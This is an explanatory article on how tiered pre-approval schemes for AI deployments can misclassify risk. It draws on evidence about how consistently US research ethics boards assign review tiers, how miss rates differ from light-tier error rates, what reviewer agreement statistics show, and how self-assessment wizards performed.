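# Tiered Pre-Approval of AI Deployments and the Risk of Misclassification

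## How tiered approval works and how it can go wrong

Tiered pre-approval is a way of deciding how closely to examine a proposed activity before it starts. An organisation sets up two or more levels of review, called tiers, and writes rules for sorting proposals among them. Most proposals go to light review, which can mean a short check, an automatic decision or no review at all. A few go to full review, where experts or a committee examine each one. Companies and governments now use the method for artificial intelligence (AI) systems ranging from meeting summarisers to programs that rank job applicants. The EU AI Act's "high-risk systems" and the US government's "high-impact AI" are legal versions of a heavy tier. The method is much older in research ethics, where US institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that review research on human subjects, have sorted studies into three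 tiers for decades.

### Why organisations sort proposals

Giving everything a full review would overwhelm the reviewers. In 2021 figures from AAHRPP (2022), which accredits research-protection programmes, the median academic organisation oversaw 1,721 active studies, about 181 per member of the review staff. The median number under a full committee was only 225. Committee approval took a median of 43.5 days from a complete submission, compared with 22 days for the middle tier and 12 for an exemption. If every study went to committee, the committees' load would grow roughly seven- or eightfold, and a researcher with a harmless questionnaire would wait six weeks instead of less than two.

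At some universities, the full committee reviews only a small share of proposals. UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, puts 61 per cent of reviews in the exempt tier, 27 per cent in the expedited tier and 2 per cent in full review. At Indiana University, turnaround figures for the last quarter of fiscal 2024 cover 525 exempt protocols, 134 expedited ones and 35 that went to the full board. These numbers don't prove that most research is harmless, because they record only which tier each proposal went to. A university that wrongly exempted dozens of risky studies would report a smaller share in full review than if it had classified them correctly.

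### The steps, from description to later checks

Whoever proposes an AI deployment first writes down what it does, whom it affects and what data it uses. They then answer a set of questions, often yes-or-no, that determine the tier. Sometimes a person reads the answers and picks the tier; at some companies, including Meta, software does part of that work. Each tier has its own conditions. For light review, these often come from a fast-track template, a set of conditions that reviewers approved in advance, and a use that meets them may start without its own full review. After launch, the deployment is subject to further checks, such as a yearly review or a duty to report changes.

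Australia's federal government has published most of these steps for its own AI uses. *Basic information*, a page from the government's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), lists sorting criteria that include whether the AI could deal directly with the public, or significantly affect it, without human review, and whether its designers intend it to use personal or classified information. DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to start assessing an in-scope use at the design stage, and to finish the assessment and apply any agreed risk treatments before deployment. According to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian computing, high-risk uses also need oversight from a designated board or senior executive and a new review every year. Under a draft of the Australian Capital Territory Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template*, projects that score as low-risk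 go ahead unchanged, and riskier ones go to an advisory group.

All of this depends on the description of the deployment. In a self-assessment, the applicant writes that description and answers the questions about it, usually while hoping to launch early.

### The three IRB tiers

The US rules for research on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, rely on a concept called minimal risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines a study as minimal-risk if the harm or discomfort it may cause is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

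A study qualifies for the lightest tier, called exempt, if it fits one of eight categories, which include research on ordinary classroom practice, taste tests of food, and surveys whose answers the investigator records without identities. The rule does not specify who decides whether a study fits. HHS, the federal health department, confirms this in guidance on the earlier version of the rule, and its Office for Human Research Protections recommends that investigators not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. Yet the same guidance allows a university to offer a yes-or-no checklist for certain categories and let the researcher begin as soon as the checklist is on file, before anyone has read it. The office judges a procedure by whether it leads to correct determinations. At Teachers College, Columbia University's school of education, the IRB's chair, a designee or a staff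 member decides.

To qualify for expedited review, a study must carry no more than minimal risk and fall within the health secretary's published list of research categories. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can approve the study or demand changes, but only the full board can reject it. UC San Diego's *Level of Review* explains that "expedited" means a single reviewer can stand in for the committee and does not refer to speed.

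All other studies go to full-board review. A majority of the members must attend the meeting, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science, and a majority of those present must approve the study. Even a minimal-risk study needs full-board review if it fits none of the listed categories. A reviewer can also move a listed study up to full review after finding that it carries more than minimal risk, but the board must then keep a record of the reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations does not require a record of why a listed study stayed in the expedited tier, so keeping a study there takes less paperwork than moving it up.

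Studies in lighter tiers also get fewer later checks. Full-board studies are normally reviewed again at least once a year, while expedited studies by default are not. Exempt studies at UC San Diego have no expiry date, and researchers can change them without telling the board as long as the change would not affect the exemption. A study placed in too light a tier therefore also misses the later review that might have caught the mistake.

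### An invented case: the benefits chatbot

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers employees' questions about benefits such as parental leave, health insurance and the pension plan. The human-resources manager describes it as a search tool for the staff handbook, with no access to personnel files. The manager answers no when asked whether the public will use it, whether it will handle personal data, and whether it will influence decisions about individuals. Those answers put the chatbot in light review, where a fast-track template for internal information tools requires that every response link to the handbook page it came from and that employees have a human to turn to. The manager confirms both conditions and the chatbot goes live that afternoon, with someone due to read a sample of the conversations in six months.

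Employees soon start typing in their diagnoses to find out whether the insurance covers a treatment. The company is now collecting health data on its own staff, and someone who trusts a wrong answer may choose the wrong plan. The company's rules require full review for this use. The manager had answered the three questions honestly based on the tool's design, but at least two of those answers were wrong about how employees would use it.

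### Counting the errors

The chatbot is a case of under-classification, because it sits in a lighter tier than the rules require. Over-classification means placing a deployment in a heavier tier than the rules require. Both terms define error relative to the rules, so if the rules themselves let a dangerous use into light review, a sorter who follows them makes no error, and the problem won't show up in any error rate.

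Now suppose a large company sorts 10,000 launches, of which 500 are risky enough to need full review:

| | Went to light review | Went to full review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed full review | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Did not need full review | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Total | 8,650 | 1,350 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of uses needing full review that went to light review instead: 100 of 500, or 20 per cent. The light-tier error rate is the share of uses in light review that should have had a heavier tier: 100 of 8,650, or about 1.2 per cent. Both fractions count the same 100 mistakes, and they differ only in what they divide by. The link between them is

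light-tier error rate = miss rate × (share of launches that are risky ÷ share of launches in light review)

which here gives 0.20 × (0.05 ÷ 0.865), or about 0.012.

Because only one launch in twenty is risky, the light-tier error rate stays small even when the sorting is terrible. If the company scrapped full review and approved all 10,000 launches through the light tier, the miss rate would be 100 per cent but the light-tier error rate would be only 5 per cent. The light-tier error rate also falls as harmless launches increase. If their number doubled and the sorting stayed equally accurate, the rate would halve to about 0.6 per cent, while one risky use in five would still escape full review. The light-tier error rate is useful for judging how far to trust any one light-tier approval. The miss rate measures how well the scheme catches risky uses, but it is harder to obtain because someone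 has to find the risky uses in both tiers.

Hospitals face the same problem when they decide which injured patients need a full trauma team. Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, studied 1,882 patients at five Swedish hospitals before and after the criteria for calling the team changed. Under the old criteria, 50 of the 93 severely injured patients did not get a full team, a miss rate of 53.8 per cent. Those 50 made up 4.8 per cent of the 1,037 patients who got a limited team or none. This light-tier error rate was just inside the American College of Surgeons' 5 per cent limit for under-triage. The new criteria cut limited alerts by almost half, with nearly all of the reduction among people with minor injuries. The light-tier error rate rose to 7.1 per cent (39 of 551), mainly because there were fewer patients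 in the light tier, while the miss rate fell to 49.4 per cent (39 of 79). Neither change was statistically significant, but someone tracking only the light-tier error rate would have concluded that triage had got worse, while someone tracking only the miss rate would have concluded that it had improved.

The gap between the two calculations is narrower where serious cases are more common. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, Holmberg, Mani and colleagues (2022) studied a group of Swedish adults, about a quarter of whom were severely injured, and counted 47 severely injured patients without a full alert. Those 47 were 11.2 per cent of the patients without a full alert and 28.8 per cent of the severely injured (the miss rate). Only 0.07 per cent of the injured children in *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* died. That paper uses the miss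 rate because critics had found that the other calculation understates under-triage when most injuries are minor. If most AI launches really are low-risk, they probably resemble the children's cases more than the Swedish adults'.

### When reviewers agree

An organisation can have two reviewers separately assign tiers to the same proposals, then compare their choices. Nobody can score a chatbot the way trained staff score every injury for a trauma registry, where the scores show afterwards who was severely injured.

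The simplest measure is percentage agreement, and it misleads when one category is rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols in which about 200 belong to a rare type. If two people each marked 200 with no overlap, they would still agree on about 98 per cent of the text. Similarly, if two reviewers each send 500 of the 10,000 launches to full review and their choices never overlap, they agree on 9,000 launches, or 90 per cent, even though they never agree that a launch is risky.

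Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the reviewers assigned tiers at random in the same overall proportions. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the two reviewers who never overlap, it is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a smaller case in which two judges give ten items a 0 or a 1 and agree on six. Their 20 judgements contain fourteen 0s and six 1s, so they would disagree on about 44 per cent of items by chance. They disagree on 40 per cent, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095.

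Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. That suits tiers, since exempt and full-board are further apart than exempt and expedited, but a reported alpha should then come with the weighting used. Krippendorff obtains 0.743 from one set of ratings when all disagreements weigh the same, and 0.815 from the same ratings when the categories are treated as ranks. Computational linguists, who use these measures heavily, generally accept values above 0.8 as reliable.

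Raters can agree well overall but barely better than chance on the hard cases. In one study that Artstein describes, four people rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for the character's direct answers, but only 0.097 for its evasive ones, which made up half the data. Reviewers of AI deployments could likewise agree on the obvious cases but barely better than chance on the borderline ones, where classification matters most.

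Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Artstein treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Two reviewers of the benefits chatbot would both read that it handles no personal data and choose light review. Reviewers can also agree on the wrong tier because they follow the same bad guideline. Disagreement is more informative, because if two reviewers put the same use in different tiers, at least one of them is wrong.

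### Risk creep, and review that spreads

Risk creep is a gradual rise in the risk of what passes through light review. It can happen when sorting becomes looser, for example because reviewers under time pressure start accepting vaguer descriptions. It can also happen when a system changes after approval. The benefits chatbot might gain access to payroll records one month and start calculating each employee's entitlement a few months later. Each change would look minor compared with the previous version.

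A light tier can also grow because regulators widen it deliberately. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule raised the number of exempt categories from six to eight, partly so that boards could concentrate on high-risk studies. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, found that exempt protocols at the research sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs rose from 6.1 per cent of the total in 2016 to 21.9 per cent in 2024. The revision's drafters intended that growth, and it would amount to risk creep only if the studies in the light tier had also become riskier. Tsan argues that protection got worse. Serious, unexpected harms from research showed no significant trend, but the share of audited consent forms that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03 to 0.12 per cent. The revision probably does not explain that rise, since the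 share had already reached 0.11 per cent in 2018, before the new rule took effect.

Review can also spread to low-risk work. The Code of Federal Regulations now guards against one form of this by listing activities that do not count as research, including oral history, journalism and biography. In the 10,000-launch example, risk creep would add to the 100 risky uses in light review or make those 100 more dangerous, while spreading review would add to the 950 harmless uses in full review. Both problems can occur at once. Seventy per cent of the cases in the example's full-review queue are already harmless, and if managers relax the sorting questions to shorten the queue, some of the 400 risky uses in it may no longer get full review.

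## How consistently research ethics boards assign the tier

A study that ran in forty American hospitals used to need approval from about forty boards, which all reviewed much the same protocol (the plan for the study) under the same federal rules. This created an unplanned test of how consistently boards assign tiers, and several research teams that the process delayed by months tallied the boards' decisions. Most of their reports are old. New evidence of this kind is scarce because, since January 2020, the Common Rule has required a single board for most federally funded studies that involve several US institutions.

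### One protocol, many boards

For *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sought approval for one observational study at 43 primary-care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, the middle tier. Ten boards expedited it, 31 required full-board review, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Since only a full board can reject a study, 32 of the 43 sites in effect gave it the heaviest review. Differences in the rules can't explain much of this variation, because every site belonged to the same department and was subject to the same regulation. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The extra scrutiny did not reliably make the study safer, as 12 sites asked for changes that would have increased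 the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

None of the 31 boards that chose full review broke a rule, because the Common Rule permits expedited review for a study that qualifies but does not require it. Choosing full review still counts as over-classification. The single exemption is the only case of under-classification among the 43.

Hospitals' reviews of a study of intensive care nurses showed a different pattern. Elaine Larson, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, and her colleagues examined how the nurses' working conditions affected the safety of patients and staff, using a survey of nurses, hospital staffing figures and federal insurance records on discharged patients. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that most of the 68 hospitals that considered the protocol expedited it, which Larson's team believed was right under the federal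 criteria, but 14 treated it as exempt and 12 sent it to the full board. If the team was right, hospitals were too lenient about as often as they were too strict. A staff survey can be exempt, but patient records raise harder questions about privacy, so a board's answer may have depended on which part of the study it focused on.

Approval took between one and 303 days. Expedited reviews took a median of 30 days and full-board reviews 25, so the lighter tier did not save time. Two of the 68 hospitals had no board, and an administrator approved the study instead. The count includes only hospitals that enrolled in the study, so it would omit any whose board refused permission.

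Boards have also disagreed about whether a study was acceptable at all. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes an investigator named Petersen's proposal to study how doctors follow national guidelines for treating high blood pressure. Petersen recounts that one board rejected the study because it considered the potential risk to patients too great, while 14 sites approved it, one through an expedited process. Petersen could not see how following a long-established guideline would put patients at risk.

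More recent figures come from lower- and middle-income countries. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, which covers hospitals that took part in an international clinical study called PARITY and hospitals that did not, reports that 47 of 62 sites needed full-board review and 15 did not. Boards in different countries work under different laws, so some of that split may reflect correct readings of different rules.

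Agreement was much better in a study of 14 US hospitals, in which nurses used pocket cards to record small operational failures during their shifts. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, found that 12 sites used expedited review and two went to the full board. One of the 12 had accepted the coordinating university's approval, so 11 of the 13 boards that decided independently chose expedited review. The sites still differed on other protections, with 12 requiring a signed consent form and two accepting spoken consent.

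The share of all possible pairs of boards that chose the same outcome provides a simple way to compare the three US studies with full counts. It equals the chance that two boards picked at random agreed.

| Study | Exempt | Expedited | Full board | Rejected | Chance that two boards agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA primary care, 43 sites | 1 | 10 | 31 | 1 | 56% |
| Intensive-care nursing, 68 hospitals | 14 | about 40 | 12 | none in the sample | about 44% |
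| Operational failures, 14 hospitals | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 74% |

These percentages are low for people applying one set of rules to one document, but they are a poor guide to how boards handle their ordinary work. Results from a single protocol can't show whether the boards are erratic or the protocol happens to sit on a boundary between tiers. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't help, because with only one item the disagreement expected by chance equals the observed disagreement by construction, so alpha is exactly 0 whether the boards split 31 to 10 or 12 to 2. The teams that publish such counts are also a selected group. Larson's team decided to survey the boards after running into difficulties, and Patel and colleagues were reporting on a research network that had built its own materials to speed up approvals.

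A larger gap in this evidence is that the US research teams thought their studies carried little risk. A board that misclassifies a minimal-risk study will usually put it in too strict a tier, because there are few lighter ones. Measuring how often boards put risky studies in too light a tier would require sending many boards a protocol that clearly needed full committee review, or reviewing studies that boards had already exempted.

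### Re-sorting 313 approved protocols

Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) collected 313 board-approved protocols for *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* and used the decision charts of the federal Office for Human Research Protections to work out the correct tier for each. The charts are a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether it fits an exempt category and, if not, whether it qualifies for expedited review. The work seems to come from a VA project whose plan, according to its grant description on the funding database Grantome, was to check review types at 10 VA sites against the federal office's method.

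The boards' decisions matched the charts for 97.8 per cent of the full-board protocols, 93.8 per cent of the expedited ones and 75 per cent of the exempt ones. Of the 60 exempt protocols, six should have had expedited review and four should have gone to the full board.

The other disagreements involved both too much review and too little. The three or so disputed full-board protocols must all have qualified for a lighter tier, because no tier is heavier than full-board review. Of the fifteen disputed exempt protocols, ten needed more review. The other five probably never needed an exemption, because the only lighter outcome on the charts is that the activity is not regulated research on human subjects at all. The disputed expedited protocols could have needed either more review or less.

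| Tier the board used | Protocols | Disagreements with the charts | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | about 3 | all too heavy |
| Expedited | 113 | about 7 | unknown |
| Exempt | 60 | 15 | 10 too light, 5 probably too heavy |

Between 10 and 17 of the 313 protocols were therefore in too light a tier, and between 8 and 15 were in too heavy a one. At the 43 VA clinics, by contrast, almost every departure was toward a heavier tier. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Green and colleagues used a protocol that belonged in the middle tier under the rules, and most boards moved it up. Hall and colleagues examined protocols that boards had left in the lowest tier and found that a sixth of them did not belong there.

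Overall agreement across the 313 protocols was about 92 per cent, but it was lowest in the tier with the fewest later checks. A study sent to a committee unnecessarily still gets reviewed, whereas Hall and colleagues point out that running non-exempt research without a board's prior approval is serious noncompliance. They conclude that exempt protocols need more scrutiny.

Sixty protocols is a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 10 of 60 runs from roughly 9 to 28 per cent. For the four protocols that needed the full board, the estimate is 7 per cent, with an interval of about 3 to 16 per cent. Both intervals assume that the protocols are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if several of the errors came from one careless board.

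The ten protocols were not necessarily dangerous. The six that should have had expedited review carried, by definition, no more than minimal risk. The four that needed the full board may have carried more, or may not have fitted any of the categories listed for expedited review. The error rate therefore measures how often the rules were misapplied, not how many people, if any, were exposed to harm as a result.

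When the board and the charts disagree, the board may be right. The charts organise the questions, but a person still has to judge whether a risk is minimal or whether a dataset really lacks identities. Someone re-sorting protocols from the paperwork alone may misread a study that the board understood after a phone call with the researcher. Some of the ten could be errors of this kind. But if a board leaves the decisive facts out of the file, nobody can check its exemption, which is a fault in itself.

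### Why the result is not a miss rate

The figure of 10 in 60 is a light-tier error rate. Converting it to a miss rate requires knowing how large the tiers are in ordinary practice, which a sample drawn tier by tier does not show. The 313 protocols include more than twice as many full-board studies as exempt ones, but that proportion reflects how the sample was drawn, and few universities would have a similar caseload.

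The miss rate can depend heavily on the sizes of the tiers. Of the about 141 protocols in the sample known to have needed the full board, 137 got it and boards had exempted four, a miss rate of about 3 per cent. Suppose the error rates within each tier stayed the same but the tiers matched those at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, where 61 per cent of reviews are exempt and 2 per cent go to the full board. Out of 1,000 reviews, 610 would be exempt, and about 41 of those would have needed the full board. The full board would see 20 studies, nearly all of them correctly placed, so the miss rate would be about two-thirds. With Indiana University's quarterly figures of 525 exempt and 35 full-board protocols, it would be about half.

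Neither figure is an estimate for those universities. Their exempt research probably includes many more harmless classroom surveys than a VA hospital's does, and the calculation leaves out mistakes in the expedited tier. But the same error rates within each tier can produce a miss rate of 3 per cent or 67 per cent, depending only on how much of the work goes through the lightest tier. A company that sends nine AI launches in ten to light review has a mix closer to Colorado Springs's than to the sample's. If it audited equal numbers of light and full reviews and pooled the results, it would greatly underestimate its miss rate.

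### What drives the differences

Marjorie Speers, then head of the accreditation body AAHRPP, distinguished necessary variation, which arises because hospitals serve different patients, from variation that arises because boards don't know the regulations well or how to use them. She put variation in decisions about exemption and expedited review mostly in the second group, which better procedures could reduce. These decisions depend on how a board interprets the regulations and what its members are comfortable doing. According to Relias Media, she also suggested two reasons expedited review can take longer than a committee meeting: a board may have too few reviewers, and a person may be less confident deciding alone than in a committee. An unsure reviewer can refer the study to the full committee.

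Larson, who sat on a board, thought boards were becoming overcautious. She said a growing worry about missing something had turned the ethics check into something like a second scientific review, even for studies that the National Institutes of Health had already examined and funded.

Klitzman (2011), in *The Myth of Community Differences as the Cause of Variations Among IRBs*, drew on interviews with 46 chairs, administrators and members of US boards. Interviewees often defended the differences between boards as a reflection of local community values. To Klitzman, the differences seemed to come more from how each board read the regulations, the institution's history, including any past trouble with federal auditors, and the personalities of board members. The interviews covered boards' decisions in general, so they bear only indirectly on the choice of tier, and people are not always good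 judges of why they decide as they do. Still, community values do not easily explain Green's result, because whether an observational study fits a federal list of categories should not depend on local moral views.

Boards had reason to fear auditors. Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks (2015) recall in *Using Quality Indicators to Assess and Improve Human Research Protection Programs* that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, federal authorities suspended research programmes at several major academic institutions for persistent noncompliance, some of which had led to the deaths of healthy volunteers. A board that exempted too much could halt a whole university's research, while the delays caused by reviewing too much fell on the researchers rather than the board.

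Boards learned the same lesson from a hospital safety project in Michigan, which aimed to reduce bloodstream infections from central-line catheters by getting hospitals to follow established good practice. The board at Johns Hopkins University exempted the project. After the results came out, the federal office said that Hopkins and the participating hospitals should have obtained full board approval and patients' consent. Patel and colleagues write that this greatly changed how people in the field saw quality-improvement work. They also suspect that pressure from oversight explains why only one of their 14 sites agreed to rely on another board's approval, although the network had strongly encouraged all of them to.

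Gunsalus, Bruner and colleagues (2006) argue in *Mission Creep in the IRB World* that the cumulative effect of such incentives was to give boards more work than they could do well. They attribute this partly to a system that rewarded documentation more than thought about hard ethical questions, and partly to universities' exaggerated precautions against shutdowns and lawsuits. Unclear definitions made this worse, since a board unsure whether an oral history counts as research can always decide to review it. The article argues from experience and examples, and does not measure how much low-risk work boards were reviewing.

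Some of the variation may start with the applicants. In many multi-site studies, a local investigator at each hospital fills in that hospital's own forms, which in Larson's study ran from one page to 31, so two boards can receive quite different descriptions of the same study. Patel and colleagues gave every site in their network a kit with a standard protocol, a template application and a sample consent form, and they credit it with much of the similarity between the boards. But the kit came from a submission that the San Antonio board had already expedited, so the later boards' agreement is weaker evidence that each would have reached the same answer alone.

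Only some of these causes apply to AI. Inexperience with the rules, unclear definitions and differing descriptions can affect any sorting scheme, but the fear of a shutdown is particular to institutions with a strong outside regulator and no product to sell. Reviewers inside a company hear first from colleagues whose launch is late, and they may choose the lower tier when in doubt unless under-classification carries a comparable penalty. The upward bias of research boards is therefore weak evidence that company reviewers will be cautious.

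### The claim of risk creep

For a long time, most published complaints about exemptions were that boards were too strict, which is not what one would expect if boards were gradually letting riskier studies through the light tiers. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined the policies of the 50 research institutions with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Many of them put exempt research through the same process as non-exempt research, which took up the time of board members and staff. The article calls this "over-compliance". By the article's own account, one of its counts may be too high because many institutions had no clearly stated policy on exempt studies. Policies are also only a guide to practice, since a university may require a form for every exemption and approve each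 form within minutes.

Loe and colleagues, who were concerned with the burden on studies that really are exempt, wanted less scrutiny of exempt research. Hall and colleagues, who counted the studies that boards had wrongly treated as exempt, wanted more. Both can be right about the facts, because a process can be slow for everyone and still catch few mistakes, particularly if the staff spend their time on formatting and consent wording. The disagreement is partly about the value of having someone other than the investigator confirm each exemption, which a reformer may see as needless review. Dropping that step would save time on the 50 exempt protocols that needed no further review, but it would make the other ten even less likely to be caught.

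Evidence of a trend would need at least two measurements, made in the same way some years apart. Hall and colleagues made only one, so their result doesn't show whether the error rate among exempt protocols was higher or lower ten years earlier. The same-protocol studies span about two decades, and the share of sites choosing full review was 72 per cent in Green's study, 18 per cent in Larson's, 14 per cent in Patel's and 76 per cent in PARITY. But the protocols and legal settings differ too much for these figures to show a trend in either direction.

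Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks compared figures from the VA's own audits of all 107 of its research facilities for 2010 to 2012, using 18 indicators with data for each year. Nine improved significantly and none got significantly worse. For instance, the share of reviewed case histories in which researchers started a study without first obtaining informed consent fell from 2.2 per cent to 0.35 per cent. Serious, unexpected harms that auditors linked to the research went from 25 in 2,102 audited protocols to 17 in 4,249. This is evidence against a general decline in standards at the VA in those years, but only weak evidence about risk creep, because none of the indicators measures whether a study was in the right tier. A wrongly exempted study with its paperwork in order would not have stood out. Three years is also a short time to detect a gradual change, and Tsan and colleagues could not completely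 rule out that some facilities had learned to make their numbers look better.

The closest thing in the record to a shift of studies into a lower tier is the growth of the exempt tier after the Common Rule changed in 2018. At VA sites, the exempt share more than tripled between 2016 and 2024. If a sixth of exempt studies were misplaced at both dates, misplaced studies would have risen from about 1 to 3.7 per cent of all protocols, even if reviewers were no less careful. This probably overstates the rise, because the new rule made some formerly non-exempt research exempt, and some of the ten errors that Hall and colleagues found might not be errors under the new categories. The larger exempt share also does not show that exempt studies became riskier.

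The claim of risk creep therefore remains unproven for research boards. There is evidence of a good deal of over-classification, and one measured rate of under-classification is high enough to worry about, but there are no repeated measurements to show whether risk in the light tier has risen. Because nobody checked exemptions regularly, a drift toward lighter tiers could have occurred without appearing in these figures.

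### Whether the right tier protects anyone

All of these studies treat assigning the correct tier as the goal. Tiers exist because heavier review is supposed to protect people, but researchers have not established how much it does. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 empirical studies of US boards. Those studies examined matters such as boards' membership, review times and how much boards differ, but none measured whether review protects research participants.

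Little had changed more than a decade later. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) bring people together to work out how to measure boards' effectiveness. In a summary of a later meeting, HHS acknowledges that no validated performance measures for the protection of human subjects exist. Min-Fu Tsan complains in *Much Remains for IRBs to Learn About Performance Measurement* (2022) that there is not even an agreed definition of a good board. Tsan would judge boards by how well they implement the Common Rule, but board review does not guarantee compliance with it either. In an audit of 104 approved protocols from leading medical centres, only 20 per cent satisfied all eight of the rule's approval criteria.

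The Common Rule bars non-exempt research from starting without approval, so researchers cannot randomly assign such studies to review or no review and compare the harms. Wrongly exempted studies are close to a natural experiment, because they ran without the review they should have had, but serious harms are too rare for a handful of these studies to be informative. At the VA's 2012 rate of 17 in 4,249 protocols, or 0.4 per cent, ten misclassified studies would be expected to produce 0.04 serious harms. Even if skipping review doubled the rate, a comparison would need nearly 6,000 studies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A comparison of low-risk studies would need more, because serious harms are presumably rarer still among them.

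The Government Accountability Office's suggestions included peer audits of boards' decisions and mock protocols, which are invented studies sent to boards as a test. The person writing a mock protocol can decide the correct tier beforehand. Some could be written to clearly need the full committee; none of the protocols in the US same-protocol studies did. An organiser could also send comparable ones every few years to see whether boards were becoming laxer. This would measure how well boards classify studies, but measuring how much protection the subsequent review provides would need a different kind of study.

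## What happens when applicants or software choose the tier

The federal decision charts that Hall and colleagues used to check boards' work can also replace some of that work. A university can turn the charts into an online form and let the researcher's answers set the tier before anyone on the board has read the protocol. Many AI review schemes start in a similar way. A form is quick and treats identical answers the same way, which boards often fail to do. But the applicant supplies the facts that decide the tier and has the strongest interest in starting.

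### Turning a rule into questions

Roughly, a survey of adults is exempt if the researcher's records don't identify anyone, or if disclosing the answers could not harm participants, for instance by getting them prosecuted or fired. A form can turn this into a series of questions. Is the study a survey of adults? Will the records identify anyone? If so, could disclosing the answers harm participants? A yes to the last question sends the study to the IRB, and a no makes it exempt.

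A researcher can report as fact that a study is a survey, but has to judge whether its answers could harm someone and give that judgement in one word. The researcher may not know what "identify" covers, since a birth date and a postcode can identify a person without a name. The form's designers may have forgotten to ask about harm. Or the researcher may understand the question but answer it optimistically, sure that the data will never leak. HHS is concerned about both investigators' lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations and their conflict of interest. A better form can help with the lack of knowledge, but it does much less about the conflict of interest.

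In 2015 the federal government proposed to supply a decision tool itself. Hurley and Avrakotos (2015) explain in *Unpacking the NPRM* that federal agencies would have presumed the tool's result correct as long as the information entered was accurate. Nobody could judge how often applicants would enter accurate information, because the government had not shown anyone the tool. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, the research community replied that it could not support a tool it had no chance to review and validate. The ethicist Celia Fisher objected that researchers with minimal training in research ethics would make difficult decisions, and that participants would bear the consequences.

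The final rule did not include the tool. Stockdale, a critic quoted in Relias Media's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*, calls self-determination "a terrible idea" that would have caused compliance problems. The final rule also kept a reviewer involved in parts of the exempt tier. Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) sets out two new exemptions for storing and reusing identifiable records or tissue samples, but both still require an IRB to check the consent and, in most cases where researchers handle the material, the privacy protections.

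### A pilot at ten universities

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money, had already started a pilot of such a tool in 2014. The tool was a form it called a wizard, which closely followed the federal decision charts. Ten universities volunteered 542 studies, each of which went through the wizard and, separately, the university's IRB. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to answer the questions and get a decision.

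The wizard fully processed only 264 of the 542 studies. It flagged roughly 30 per cent for possible closer review, for example because they involved children or prisoners, or because the researcher was also the participants' teacher. It flagged another 120 studies (22 per cent) because the answers contained anomalies. A cautious tool should stop doubtful cases, but the anomalies suggested that investigators were struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects", which determine whether the rules apply at all.

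The wizard's decision matched the IRB's for 81 per cent of the 264 studies that got through, leaving about 50 disagreements. A case-by-case review found at least 10 of these in which the university had applied stricter criteria than the federal rules require, and up to 23 in which the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. Without these two groups of disagreements, agreement "might have been as high as 94%".

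| What counts as agreement | Studies out of 264 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The wizard and the IRB reached the same decision | about 214 | 81% |
| Also the 10 cases of stricter university criteria | about 224 | 85% |
| Also the 23 possible misunderstandings | about 247 | 94% |

Adjusting for stricter criteria is reasonable, since the wizard applied the federal rules and the university had added its own. Adjusting for misunderstandings is much harder to defend. The pilot was meant to find out whether investigators could determine exempt status accurately with the tool's help, so when an investigator misreads a category and gets the wrong answer, the tool has failed. In live use, nobody would correct the misunderstanding before the study began. The 94 per cent figure is better read as an estimate of how the wizard would perform if every user understood it, and the 85 per cent figure as an estimate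 of how it performed with the users it had.

The Association's article gives the total number of disagreements but not their direction, so neither percentage shows how many studies would have escaped review. The fifty disagreements could be any mix of harmless surveys waiting needlessly for a board and studies starting without the review they needed. Some details hint at the direction. Where a university used stricter criteria, the wizard must have chosen the lighter outcome. The article also reports that the wizard did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or substance abuse, in studies that might identify participants. A missing question of that kind can only produce wrongful exemptions. If all 40 or so disagreements that remain after the first adjustment were wrongful exemptions, they would make up 15 per cent of the processed studies. If none were,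 the tool's errors would only have caused unnecessary reviews.

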